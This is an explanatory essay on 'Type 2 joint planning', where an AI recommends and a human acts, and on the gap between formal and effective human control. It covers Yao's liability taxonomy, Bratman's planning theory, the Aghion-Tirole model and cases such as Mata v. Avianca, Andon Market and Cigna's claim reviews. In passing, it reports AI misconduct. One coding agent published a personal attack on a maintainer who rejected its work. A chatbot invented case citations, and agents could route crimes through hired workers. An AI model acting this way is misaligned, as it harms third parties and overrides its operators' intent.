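# Type 2 joint planning: AI recommends, humans act, and who controls the decision

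## How an AI can plan and a human act

In Type 2 joint planning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system supplies a plan, such as a diagnosis, a legal argument, a financial strategy or a route through a city, and a human carries it out but is free to decline. The name comes from Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a proposal about tort law, which governs who must pay when one party wrongfully harms another, but the practice is older. According to *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), algorithms often only advise even where they outperform people, because regulations and ethical principles require a human to stay accountable for consequential choices. Whether the person who takes the last step has really made the choice is harder to settle, and depends on what happened in the earlier steps.

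### From prediction to execution

Suppose a lawyer opposing a motion to dismiss her client's case asks a chatbot for precedents. It gives her six, with courts and dates, and she pastes them into her brief and files it. Yao's main example of Type 2 planning, *Mata v. Avianca*, follows this pattern. In that case, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers over a brief that cited judicial opinions ChatGPT had invented.

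Four steps lead from the lawyer's question to the filing. The first is prediction. A language model, the software behind a chatbot, assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next in a text. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* gives the example of "The cat sat on the", where the model gives some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". This process can produce a convincing case name whether or not the case exists. The second step is recommendation, when the chatbot presents the resulting text as a list of cases worth citing. The third is the decision, when the lawyer chooses to rely on the list, and the fourth is execution, when she files the brief. Until she files, the list has no effect on her client or the court.

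A chatbot delivers predictions and recommendations in one block of text, which makes them easy to confuse. A prediction describes how things are or will be, while a recommendation adds an aim and a view of what would serve it. For example, a program might estimate a patient's risk of internal bleeding, but whether to operate also depends on the dangers of surgery and what the patient wants. Some systems recommend only what information to look at. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* models an algorithm that picks the tests a doctor should use and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, so the best selection depends partly on how well the doctor can use the results.

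In practice, a human's decision can also differ from the AI's recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on decision support for medical emergencies. AI information and recommendations improved diagnostic accuracy, but some participants made an incorrect decision even after receiving a correct recommendation. The participants were trained experts, who may rely on such systems less than other people would.

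According to *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), most models of human decision-making share a similar sequence in which a person observes the world, interprets the information, chooses a course of action and carries it out. AI recommenders save time mainly by reducing or removing the person's need to do the first two steps. In Type 2 planning, this leaves the person less able to judge the recommendation. A lawyer who has not read the six cases can still refuse to cite them, but she has almost no basis for doing so.

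### Plans as commitments

Yao takes the idea of a plan from Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University who has developed a planning theory of action since the 1980s. Bratman uses "plan" to mean a commitment that rules out alternatives and organises later choices, whereas in everyday speech a plan can be a forecast or a scheme on paper.

In the lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. He has to work out how to get there, so he buys an airline ticket. The plan rules out a ticket to Paris. He leaves the journey from the airport for later, because people have neither the mental resources nor the information to settle every detail in advance. Plans are therefore normally partial. As the planner fills them in, he is under rational pressure to find the means to his end in good time, to keep his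 plans compatible with one another, and to avoid reopening settled questions without new information.

Desires and beliefs differ from intentions. Bratman (2008) points out in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* that a person can want two incompatible things without being irrational. A person can also believe that they will offend someone at a party without having to work out how, but if they intended to offend someone, they would need a method.

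In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used this theory to design an artificial agent with limited time to think. They distinguished the plans an agent has adopted from "plans-as-recipes", which are stored in a library and amount to beliefs about which actions would produce which results. Their design did not address people taking advice from machines, but the distinction fits the lawyer's situation well. The chatbot's list is a recipe when it appears on her screen and becomes her plan when she decides to build the brief around it.

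Adopting the list also affects how the lawyer treats new options and information. In the 1988 design, a filter screens out options that conflict with existing plans, and an override mechanism reopens the question only under conditions the designer has specified. An agent needs to reconsider often enough to catch signs of trouble, but not so often that it loses the benefit of having planned. The lawyer faces the same trade-off if, the evening before her deadline, she cannot find one of the six cases in a legal database. She could treat this as a reason to check all six, or assume the database has a gap and carry on.

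### Five conditions for acting together

Bratman extended the theory from one person's plans to joint activity. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to one another constantly and avoid collisions, yet they are not walking together as two friends are. Yao lists five conditions, drawn from Bratman's account of "shared cooperative activity", that mark the difference. Two neighbours painting a house can illustrate them:

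- **Shared intention.** Each neighbour intends that they paint the house together, and not merely that he paints his own wall.
- **Interlocking subplans.** One plans to scrape off the old paint because the other plans to follow with primer.
- **Mutual responsiveness.** When one falls behind, the other slows down or comes over to help.
- **Commitment.** Each returns on the second day as long as the other does.
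- **Common knowledge.** Each knows that the other intends all this, and knows that the other knows it too.

Bratman's own lists differ somewhat from Yao's. *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman 1999, a reprint of the original paper) begins from three features, which *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman 2003) lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The five "building blocks" in Bratman's 2022 lecture are closer to Yao's list. One of them requires each person to pursue the joint activity partly through the other's intention, so throwing a companion into the trunk of a car and driving him to Boston would not count as going there together.

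Yao writes that the five conditions must hold for people to act jointly, but Bratman claims only that they are sufficient. He leaves open whether people could act together in some other way, so a missing condition does not prove that no joint action took place. Bratman also built the theory for small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else. It covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. Type 2 planning looks more like the orchestra, because the AI supplies the content and humans perform it, although the humans may ignore what the AI recommends.

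### Why Yao treats the conditions as a diagnostic

These differences matter less because Yao denies that a chatbot and its user really act together. Yao holds that current AI systems form no shared intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge, but create a "functional illusion" of cooperation. A chatbot revises its answer after criticism, breaks a goal into steps and keeps track of a long exchange, which resembles responsiveness, interlocking plans and persistence. Users often mistake this for real cooperation, and then delegate more and check less.

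The five conditions therefore work as a checklist for finding where the apparent cooperation broke down. The rules of liability come from how the common law already treats people who act in concert, hire contractors or rely on consultants, and Yao does not derive them from the conditions. Bratman's theory helps explain why control, authorisation and reliance already matter in law.

Philosophers are less settled about machine intentions than Yao's denial suggests. Goldstein and Levinstein concluded in 2026 that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. In the abstract of *Intention-like representations in language models?* on PhilPeople, Iwan Williams of the University of Copenhagen reports that some representations inside these models resemble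 intentions in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ones. Yao's method works whether or not models have intentions, since it depends on what the user authorised, controlled and could know.

### Yao's taxonomy

Yao sorts human-AI interactions into autonomous drift, pure tool use and joint planning, and divides joint planning into two types by which side has planning authority.

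| Category | Relation between human and AI | Yao's example | Law that Yao would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drift | The AI changes its own subgoals or acts without checking back with the user | A companion chatbot comes to encourage self-harm in a vulnerable user | Strict product liability, by analogy with an employee who abandons the job for private purposes |
| Pure tool use | The human controls every step | A calculator or a search engine | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings |
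| Joint planning, Type 1 | The human sets a goal; the AI chooses and carries out the steps | An agent seeking a speaking slot at Davos agrees to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs | The control test for independent contractors |
| Joint planning, Type 2 | The AI supplies the plan; the human carries it out or declines | Lawyers file precedents that a chatbot generated | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information on which others rely) |

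Yao defines Type 2 as the AI controlling the "what" while the human controls the "how" and whether to execute at all. Type 1 reverses the terms, but "what" has a different meaning there. In Type 1 it is the goal, such as getting to speak at Davos, while in Type 2 it is the content of the recommendation. The lawyer chose the goal of defeating the motion and performed the final act. The chatbot supplied the part in between, which determined what the court would read.

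Yao argues that this planning relationship, rather than the software's internal design, should decide which legal doctrine applies. Yao contrasts this taxonomy with an earlier one by the legal scholar S. Shrestha, which separates preprogrammed "automated" AI from "autonomous" AI that learns. Yao's reasons are partly about evidence. People give AI systems vague instructions, so their exact intentions are hard to prove, and researchers cannot yet interpret the workings of a neural network reliably enough to satisfy a court. But the exchange between user and system leaves a record that a court can read.

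So the same system can fall into different categories at different moments. In Yao's example, an operator told a coding agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work, which is Type 1 planning. After a software maintainer rejected its contribution, the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on him. Yao considers the writing of that attack closer to drift. Courts should therefore classify the step that caused the harm, using the interaction log, the time-stamped record of what the user asked and what the AI answered or did. Yao would have them ask whether the log contains a goal from the human, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful step, whether that step stayed within the system's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation.

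Those questions distinguish Type 1 planning from drift. They help less with Type 2, because the human performs the harmful step, often outside the software. A chatbot's log would record what the lawyer asked and what she received, but not whether she opened a law report before filing.

### Where Type 2 planning fails

In the lawyer's case, most of the conditions appear to hold. The chatbot answers her follow-up questions, the citations fit her argument, and the shared task continues to the end. According to Yao, the missing condition is common knowledge, because the lawyer does not know where the citations came from or whether anyone has verified them, and an invented case can look exactly like a real one. Yao would have a court examine whether the system distinguished generated text from retrieved documents, gave sources, and warned her to check them.

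Taken literally, this diagnosis applies to too many cases. If AI systems cannot take part in common knowledge, the condition fails in every exchange with a chatbot, including the ones that end well. The bad cases differ because the user lacks information about the source and reliability of what she has received. *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency* (Blomberg 2016) argues that people can be jointly responsible for an action without common knowledge, but this explanation survives that objection because it depends only on what the user knows. For example, a lawyer needs to know whether a precedent exists, whichever theory of joint action is right.

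Yao works through only one Type 2 case in detail, which is weak evidence that missing knowledge is the typical failure. Other recommendations could fail for different reasons. For example, a doctor might know precisely how uncertain a suggested diagnosis is but have no time to test it.

The framework proposes how courts should allocate responsibility under United States tort law. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it against the outcomes of actual cases or the ways people ordinarily rely on AI. Yao regards the taxonomy itself, however, as independent of any one legal system. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a person affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation of the AI's part in them, and the taxonomy would help establish whether the system acted itself or recommended a step that an official then took. The proposal also depends on detailed logs,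 which the developer or deployer usually controls and may have reason to keep incomplete. Yao would let courts draw adverse inferences from missing records. Yao also calls for experiments on whether displays of uncertainty help users judge a recommendation or overload them.

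## Where this kind of joint planning begins and ends

Yao's definition gives the AI the "what" and the human the "how", together with the choice of whether to act at all. These powers can come apart in ways the definition does not mention. To classify a borderline case, one can take a single step of the interaction and ask three questions about it:

1. Who supplied the content of the step?
2. Who chose the manner of carrying it out?
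3. Who could have stopped it?

In Type 2 planning, the AI supplies the content, while a human chooses the manner and can stop the step. If the human also supplies the content, the AI is only a tool. If the AI chooses both the content and the manner, the step is Type 1 planning, or autonomous drift if it no longer serves a goal the user set.

| Step | Who supplied the content | Who chose the manner | Who could stop it | Classification |
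|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking something up with a search engine | The user, who writes the query and picks among the results | The user | The user | Pure tool use |
| Driving a route from a navigation app | The app | The driver | The driver, at any junction | Type 2 |
| Filing a court document that an AI drafted | The AI | The lawyer | The lawyer, until she files | Type 2 |
| Treating a patient on an AI's diagnosis | The AI | The doctor | The doctor or the patient | Type 2 |
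| Paying a bill through an agent that asks permission | The agent | The agent | The user, until he approves | Type 1 with a gate |

Whether using a search engine or a diagnostic program counts as Type 2 planning can depend on the product. A search engine that returns a list of links is a tool, but many now write an answer above the links, and a person who follows that answer is doing Type 2 planning. *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration* (Simmler and Frischknecht, 2020) describes one program that suggests diagnoses when someone enters symptoms, and another that settles on a single diagnosis and orders the medication without human influence. Using the second program is not Type 2 planning, even if its diagnosis is the same.

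The question about stopping concerns only the recognised right to stop. A person may hold that right and be unable to use it well.

### A click of approval

The agent that asks before paying a bill could also look like Type 2. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) also separates recommendation, decision and execution. In those terms, the agent's request is a recommendation and the user's click is a decision, as in the lawyer's case. Only the execution differs, because software makes the payment.

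Acting on an AI's recommendation can resemble approving an action that an AI agent then carries out. A lawyer who files electronically also clicks a button and leaves the rest to software, but the filing system sends the document she has in front of her. After a user approves a payment, the agent may still choose the account, date or method, and the user sees only the agent's description of what it will do. People who carry out a plan themselves also get more chances to notice a mistake. For example, a driver following an app's route can see that the road ahead is flooded.

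A workable rule is to ask whether the AI still has choices to make after the click. If it does, the case is Type 1 with a gate. If the request fixes the payee, amount, account and date, and the AI can't change any of them, the click has the same function as the lawyer's, and Type 2 is the better label.

Yao would require an agent to describe its planned action and get confirmation before doing anything that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before some operations, but Yao observes that technical risk triggers these requests, and that risk may be low for a large payment or a published accusation. Users can also switch an agent to an autonomous mode, in which they can still stop the agent in general but have no opportunity to stop a particular payment. Yao would treat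 an informed choice of this mode as relaxing the user's control, which may increase the user's share of the fault but would not allow the agent to act without limits.

### When an AI hires people

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, opened in February 2026. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). The tasks have included taking photographs, attending meetings and surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti.

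A longer-running example is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Its owner, the start-up Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease, gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna chose the stock, set the prices, advertised jobs and offered some applicants work after a five- to fifteen-minute phone call. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay.

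Suppose Luna tells one of the workers to rearrange a shelf. Luna supplied the content, the worker chooses how to do it, and the worker could refuse. By the three questions, this is Type 2, which seems wrong because an employee who refuses instructions may lose their job. The questions leave out authority. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) distinguishes managing, which means directing others from a position of authority, from advising, where the adviser has no authority over the person advised. Type 2 planning should cover only advice. The paper reviews 54 experimental studies of human-AI teams. The AI advised in 32 of them and managed in two, so their findings may not hold for people with an AI boss.

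From Andon Labs' point of view, the arrangement is Type 1, because the company set the goal and Luna selected the shop workers as a means to reach it. The workers may control very little of the "how". When two psychiatrists tried to buy something in June, Luna was offline, and the employee could not take their money because nobody had authorised it.

A worker on RentAHuman has more freedom because they can ignore a listing, but they may know only the task and not the plan behind it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents could commit physical crimes through people hired this way, with the user and the agent both passing tasks down a chain of command. For example, a person asked to photograph a building can refuse, but they can't judge the burglary plan behind the request if they have never seen it.

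### Advice to do nothing

A chatbot might tell a man with chest pain that he has indigestion and need not go to hospital, so he stays at home. The chatbot supplied the content, and he could have gone to hospital at any time. But the question about manner has no answer, because staying at home takes no method.

The case still belongs to Type 2. In Bratman's terms, the man who accepts this advice has adopted a plan, which settles the question and rules out calling an ambulance. If he had never thought of going, he would have made no such commitment, although an observer would have seen the same thing.

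In most Type 2 cases, the human's control over the last step offers some protection against a bad plan, since nothing happens until the human acts. If a lawyer cannot decide whether to file, for example, the chatbot's list has no effect. But that control offers no protection when the chatbot advises a man to stay home rather than go to the hospital, because he will stay home unless he decides to go.

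Some of Yao's rules for courts fit this situation better than others. The sorting rule starts from a harmful step, and the confirmation gates apply to an agent's risky actions, but here the agent only wrote text, and the log may end there. Yao's demand for epistemic metadata fits better because it applies whenever a person might rely on a recommendation in making a consequential decision. Epistemic metadata is information about a recommendation's sources, confidence and limits. A decision to stay at home can be consequential enough to require it.

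### A human goal and an AI strategy

Type 1 and Type 2 planning differ in who carries out the strategy. Who sets the goal doesn't separate them, because humans set it in Type 1 and in most Type 2 cases, including the lawyer's. A user who sets a goal and asks the AI only for a strategy is therefore doing Type 2 planning. If Luna had only written a business plan and the staff of Andon Labs had opened the shop themselves, the planning would have been Type 2, even with the same goal and strategy.

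It can also be hard to separate a goal from a strategy. Almost any kind of shop could try to "make a profit", so Luna's choice of books, candles, prints and games determined what kind of business Andon Labs would own. Yao's case of the agent that agreed to a sponsorship at Davos is vague in the same way. A user may authorise broad outreach but intend only meetings or a speaking slot, and Yao accepts that the wording of the instruction can support either side.

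*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) contrasts measurable goals, such as finding the cheapest vendor, with ambiguous ones, such as improving workers' health. The vaguer the goal, the more an AI's strategy also defines what the goal is. A manager who asks an AI for a strategy on workers' health will probably also receive a view of what health means. If the strategy aims at fewer days of sick leave, she may adopt that target without having chosen it.

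### Why Yao classifies stages

Andon Market's first dismissal is hard to describe with a single label. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and humans at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

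Writing the policy was Type 1 planning, since Luna chose it as a way to run the shop. The dismissal was Type 2, because people raised the question of the worker's future, reviewed the answer and acted on it. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff also approve significant purchases. According to Lichtenberg, co-founder Lukas Petersson describes the company's businesses as having no human decision-makers. That may be close to the truth for the choice of candles, but it doesn't describe the dismissal.

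Yao divides the case of the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer in the same way. The agent received a broad instruction, drifted into writing the attack, and then published it. Publication raised a Type 1 problem again, because the agent took a legally consequential step without confirmation. The safeguards differ by stage. The operator could have granted less autonomy, and the developer could have required a review before anything went online. A court that had to give the whole incident one label would overlook one of these safeguards.

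People using this method can still disagree about where a stage begins. A developer could describe the dismissal as a human decision that happened to follow some advice. The dismissed worker could begin months earlier, when Luna wrote the policy and failed to apply it. Yao's instruction to begin with the harmful step narrows the dispute but does not determine how much of the earlier history counts.

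### Other ways to divide the work

Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation in 1978, from a human doing everything to a computer doing everything. In the 2000 version by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the computer offers a full set of options at level two, a few at level three and one at level four. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts.

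Type 2 planning covers levels two to four, and the bill-paying agent belongs at level five. Level six resembles the advice to stay at home in that the computer's choice stands if the human says nothing. The scale therefore adds two distinctions to Yao's types: how many options the human sees, and whether the human must act to permit the plan or to prevent it.

A single level of automation can obscure differences between the stages of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also separated four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it) and allowed each to have its own degree of automation. A navigation app and a medical chatbot can both be Type 2, but the app collects its own traffic data, while the chatbot may have only what the patient has typed. If the patient leaves out a symptom, the advice may be wrong, and neither the chatbot nor a later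 reader of the log could detect why.

Simmler and Frischknecht argue that levels of automation need a second axis for technical autonomy, or how independently the machine works on its share of the task. Two self-driving cars can both be fully automated even if only one learns and changes its behaviour. Yao leaves such design differences out of the classification, but they still affect the executor. For example, a doctor who has learned when to distrust a diagnostic program may have to learn this again after the program adapts.

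Marx and colleagues propose a loop that runs from trigger to decision to execution, with optional controls after the decision and after the execution. In one of their manufacturing examples, a car part arrives, a system judges whether the paint is defective, and the part is either removed or sent on. Including the trigger is useful because it can show who started the process. Humans triggered the dismissal at Andon Market, for example, which none of the three questions would reveal. But the loop combines proposing and choosing in the decision stage, and the boundary of Type 2 planning lies between them.

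In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024), Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues classify whole systems by who is in charge. In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI makes the decisions and people correct or guide it, for example by giving feedback to a program that recommends videos. In an AI-in-the-loop system, a human makes the decisions and the AI assists. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. The AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes, and she can answer that relieving the acute pain matters more.

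Type 2 planning seems to be AI-in-the-loop by definition, but Natarajan and colleagues list route planning as a task to automate with minimal human input. Yao includes navigation routes among the recommendations that a human follows. Both descriptions are accurate, because the app computes the route almost alone and the driver decides whether to take it. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the classification depends on the scale of the task. A narrow task such as identifying drug interactions suits automation, while the wider task of diagnosis needs a human in charge. Their scheme also affects evaluation, since the route-finding software can be tested by its accuracy, but testing the driver and the app together requires finding out where the driver actually goes.

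### Does the AI control the "what"?

Yao's statement that the AI "controls the what" is false if "controls" is meant in a strong sense, because the lawyer may discard all six cases. "Supplies" would be more accurate.

The weaker reading is that the AI determines which options the human considers, which can be true even when the human has full authority. Natarajan and colleagues describe the AI in an AI-in-the-loop system as presenting a set of allowable actions with their possible consequences. In their medical example, the physician selects and tailors a treatment plan from candidates that the AI generated. She can reject every candidate, but doing so won't add the best treatment to the list if the AI left it out.

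Most of the hard cases support this weaker reading. The user of the bill-paying agent approves or rejects a single payment, the man with chest pain stops thinking about the hospital, and the manager inherits a definition of health. The AI compels no one in these cases, but it narrows the options each person considers.

The dismissal at Andon Market is an exception. The worker had been late for months, but Luna proposed the dismissal only after Andon Labs asked about the worker's fit. The case of the physician with the diabetic patient is similar, because she had formed her own plan before the AI commented on it.

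How much the AI controls the "what" therefore depends on whether the human has another source of options. A taxi driver who has worked in a city for twenty years can compare the app's route with several of her own, while a tourist in a hired car knows only the app's route. Both can turn off at the next junction, and the answers to the three questions are the same for both, but the app has more control over the tourist's route.

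## The right to refuse and the ability to refuse

The tourist and the taxi driver have the same right to leave the app's route, but the taxi driver is far more likely to know when to do it. Formal control is the recognised right to accept or reject a recommendation. Effective control is the ability to use that right well, and it depends on six conditions. Each case below lacks one condition and meets the other five.

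| Condition | A case in which only this condition is missing |
|---|---|
| Authority to depart from the recommendation | A pharmacist can show that a program's recommended dose is too high, but hospital rules let only physicians change it |
| Access to its grounds | An experienced loan officer sees a program's credit score but not the bank records behind it |
| Competence to judge the grounds | A homeowner has every calculation for removing a wall, and could simply keep the wall, but cannot tell whether the new beam is strong enough |
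| Time | A radiologist could check an AI's reading of a scan in five minutes, but the next scan arrives after thirty seconds |
| An alternative to fall back on | A captain can see that the recommended channel is risky, but the only other way into harbour is closed |
| A bearable cost of refusing | A delivery driver knows a safer route than the app's and may take it, but each departure lowers the score that decides next week's shifts |

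Of the six people, only the pharmacist lacks formal control. The loan officer, the homeowner and the radiologist cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one, so they would be guessing if they refused. The captain and the driver know the recommendation is bad but may follow it anyway. Better explanations would therefore help the loan officer but not the driver.

The conditions come in degrees, and one can sometimes make up for another. With enough time, for example, the homeowner could hire an engineer who has the competence he lacks. But a forty-page explanation is of little use to someone with thirty seconds to read it. Even meeting all six conditions doesn't guarantee a good decision, because people who can check a machine's output often don't.

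### Aghion and Tirole's model

Economists have studied the same gap inside companies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. This happens because a boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but will not want to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

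Their model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who investigates and makes proposals. With a human as the principal and an AI as the agent, it works as follows:

1. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at the start. At least one is so bad that nobody would want to choose at random.
2. The human investigates. With probability E she learns what every project is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing.
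3. The AI also investigates, and becomes informed with probability e.
4. If the human is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the AI proposes.
5. If only the AI is informed, it proposes the project it favours. The human accepts, because the proposal is better for her on average than doing nothing, and choosing for herself could be disastrous.
6. If neither is informed, nothing happens.

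The human therefore decides with probability E, and the AI's proposal prevails with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the human decides in 20% of cases, the AI's proposal prevails in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, and nothing happens in the remaining 8%. Although the human has the right to overrule the AI in every case, the AI's proposals prevail in 78% of the cases where something happens.

Whether this is bad for her depends on how closely the AI's preferences match hers. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, and αB the average value to her of the AI's favourite, where α is above 0 and at most 1. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

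EB + (1 − E)eαB.

In the example, this is about 0.85B if α is 0.9 and 0.42B if α is 0.3. The AI settles 72% of cases either way, so that share alone does not show how well the arrangement serves her.

In the model, she may also have a reason to stay uninformed. A small increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B to her per unit, and she stops investigating when the disutility of further effort exceeds that. If α is 0.9 and the AI improves from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9, that value falls from 0.55B to 0.19B. A better AI therefore gives her less reason to check its work, even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

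Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority. An overloaded principal has little time to learn about each project and ends up endorsing many that she would otherwise have rejected. Outside members of a thesis jury who get involved only when the thesis arrives have the authority and competence to refuse it, but they usually have to accept it because they lack the time.

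### Why an AI adviser may not fit the model

Rubber-stamping makes sense in the model because the two parties' interests overlap. In the basic version, the agent's favourite project always benefits the principal or at least does her no harm. Aghion and Tirole's agent may still prefer a different project because it offers perks or better career prospects. An AI may want neither, but the company that built or configured it has its own interests, which can influence the AI's recommendations. Unlike the principal in the model, the user may also not know how large α is.

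The model also assumes that an uninformed agent admits ignorance. He prefers to recommend nothing, because a random project could be very bad for him too. The chatbot in *Mata v. Avianca* instead supplied cases that did not exist. If an AI always makes a proposal and the human cannot tell when it is guessing, she will accept its proposals in all of the 80% of cases in which she is uninformed. One in ten of those proposals would be a guess. If a guess reduced her payoff by 10B on average, she would lose almost all of the 0.85B she could otherwise expect.

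A third difference is that a chatbot does not research less carefully because its user overruled it last week. In a company, a boss who frequently interferes discourages her subordinates from investigating, so an overloaded boss loses some control but gains some initiative from them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the overall effect on her could be positive or negative. A chatbot's user gains no extra initiative from it by being too busy to check.

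A footnote to the model considers a more encouraging case, where some of the projects the agent might propose would harm the principal and the agent can prove which ones. Even an uninformed principal can then refuse to approve anything until she has seen that proof. Similarly, a lawyer who knows nothing about the relevant precedents could refuse to cite any case without a link to the opinion in a court's own database. This works only if she can easily verify the evidence, so the chatbot's assurance that a case is real would not be enough.

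### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it, tracking and tracing. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), which van den Hoven co-authored, restates both.

The tracking condition requires the human and the AI, as one system, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have.

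Tracing overlaps with access to grounds and competence, but it does not require the executor to be the person who understands the system. A diagnostic program could meet the tracing condition if its designer understands it thoroughly, even if the doctor using it does not. The six conditions are stricter here because they depend on what the doctor herself can do.

Tracking concerns whether the outcome would change if the relevant facts did. The six conditions don't cover this, because they concern what a person is able to do. A reviewer could meet all six and still approve everything out of boredom, in which case the system would fail the tracking condition.

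Neither tracking nor tracing covers time, alternatives or the consequences of refusing. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues come closer by proposing that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. They also acknowledge criticism that meaningful human control is ill-defined and gives designers little concrete guidance. Tracking does at least suggest a practical test, which is to change a relevant fact and see whether the decision changes.

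### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check certain bills after treatment. The program checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one that Cigna accepts as a reason for the test or procedure. If it isn't, the bill goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in all. One former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took ten seconds. Another doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months. Reviewing those claims for two minutes each would have taken about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

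According to former employees, the doctors signed without seeing patient records. If so, they had the authority to refuse and the training to judge a claim, but not the information or the time.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a physician, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

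Cigna called the coverage "riddled with factual errors". According to the company, PxDx matches codes without algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says PxDx automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. The treating doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, from Becker's, adds the company's statement that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review in batches of no more than 50. The former doctor also spoke of batches of 50, so the disagreement is about what the physician does with them.

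Even if PxDx is only a code-matching program, it divides the work as Type 2 planning does, because software proposes the denial and a doctor makes it official. Patients in California sued over this arrangement. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors operated the program. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument. Its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

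At that stage the court had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed later that month, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Its lawyers wrote that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial. The two sides proposed a timetable that gave them until 24 December 2026 to argue whether the case could proceed as a class action, and they could not estimate a trial date.

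### Lavender's 20 seconds

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to a summary of the investigation in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why it had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was male. An officer quoted in Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) said they had "zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval.

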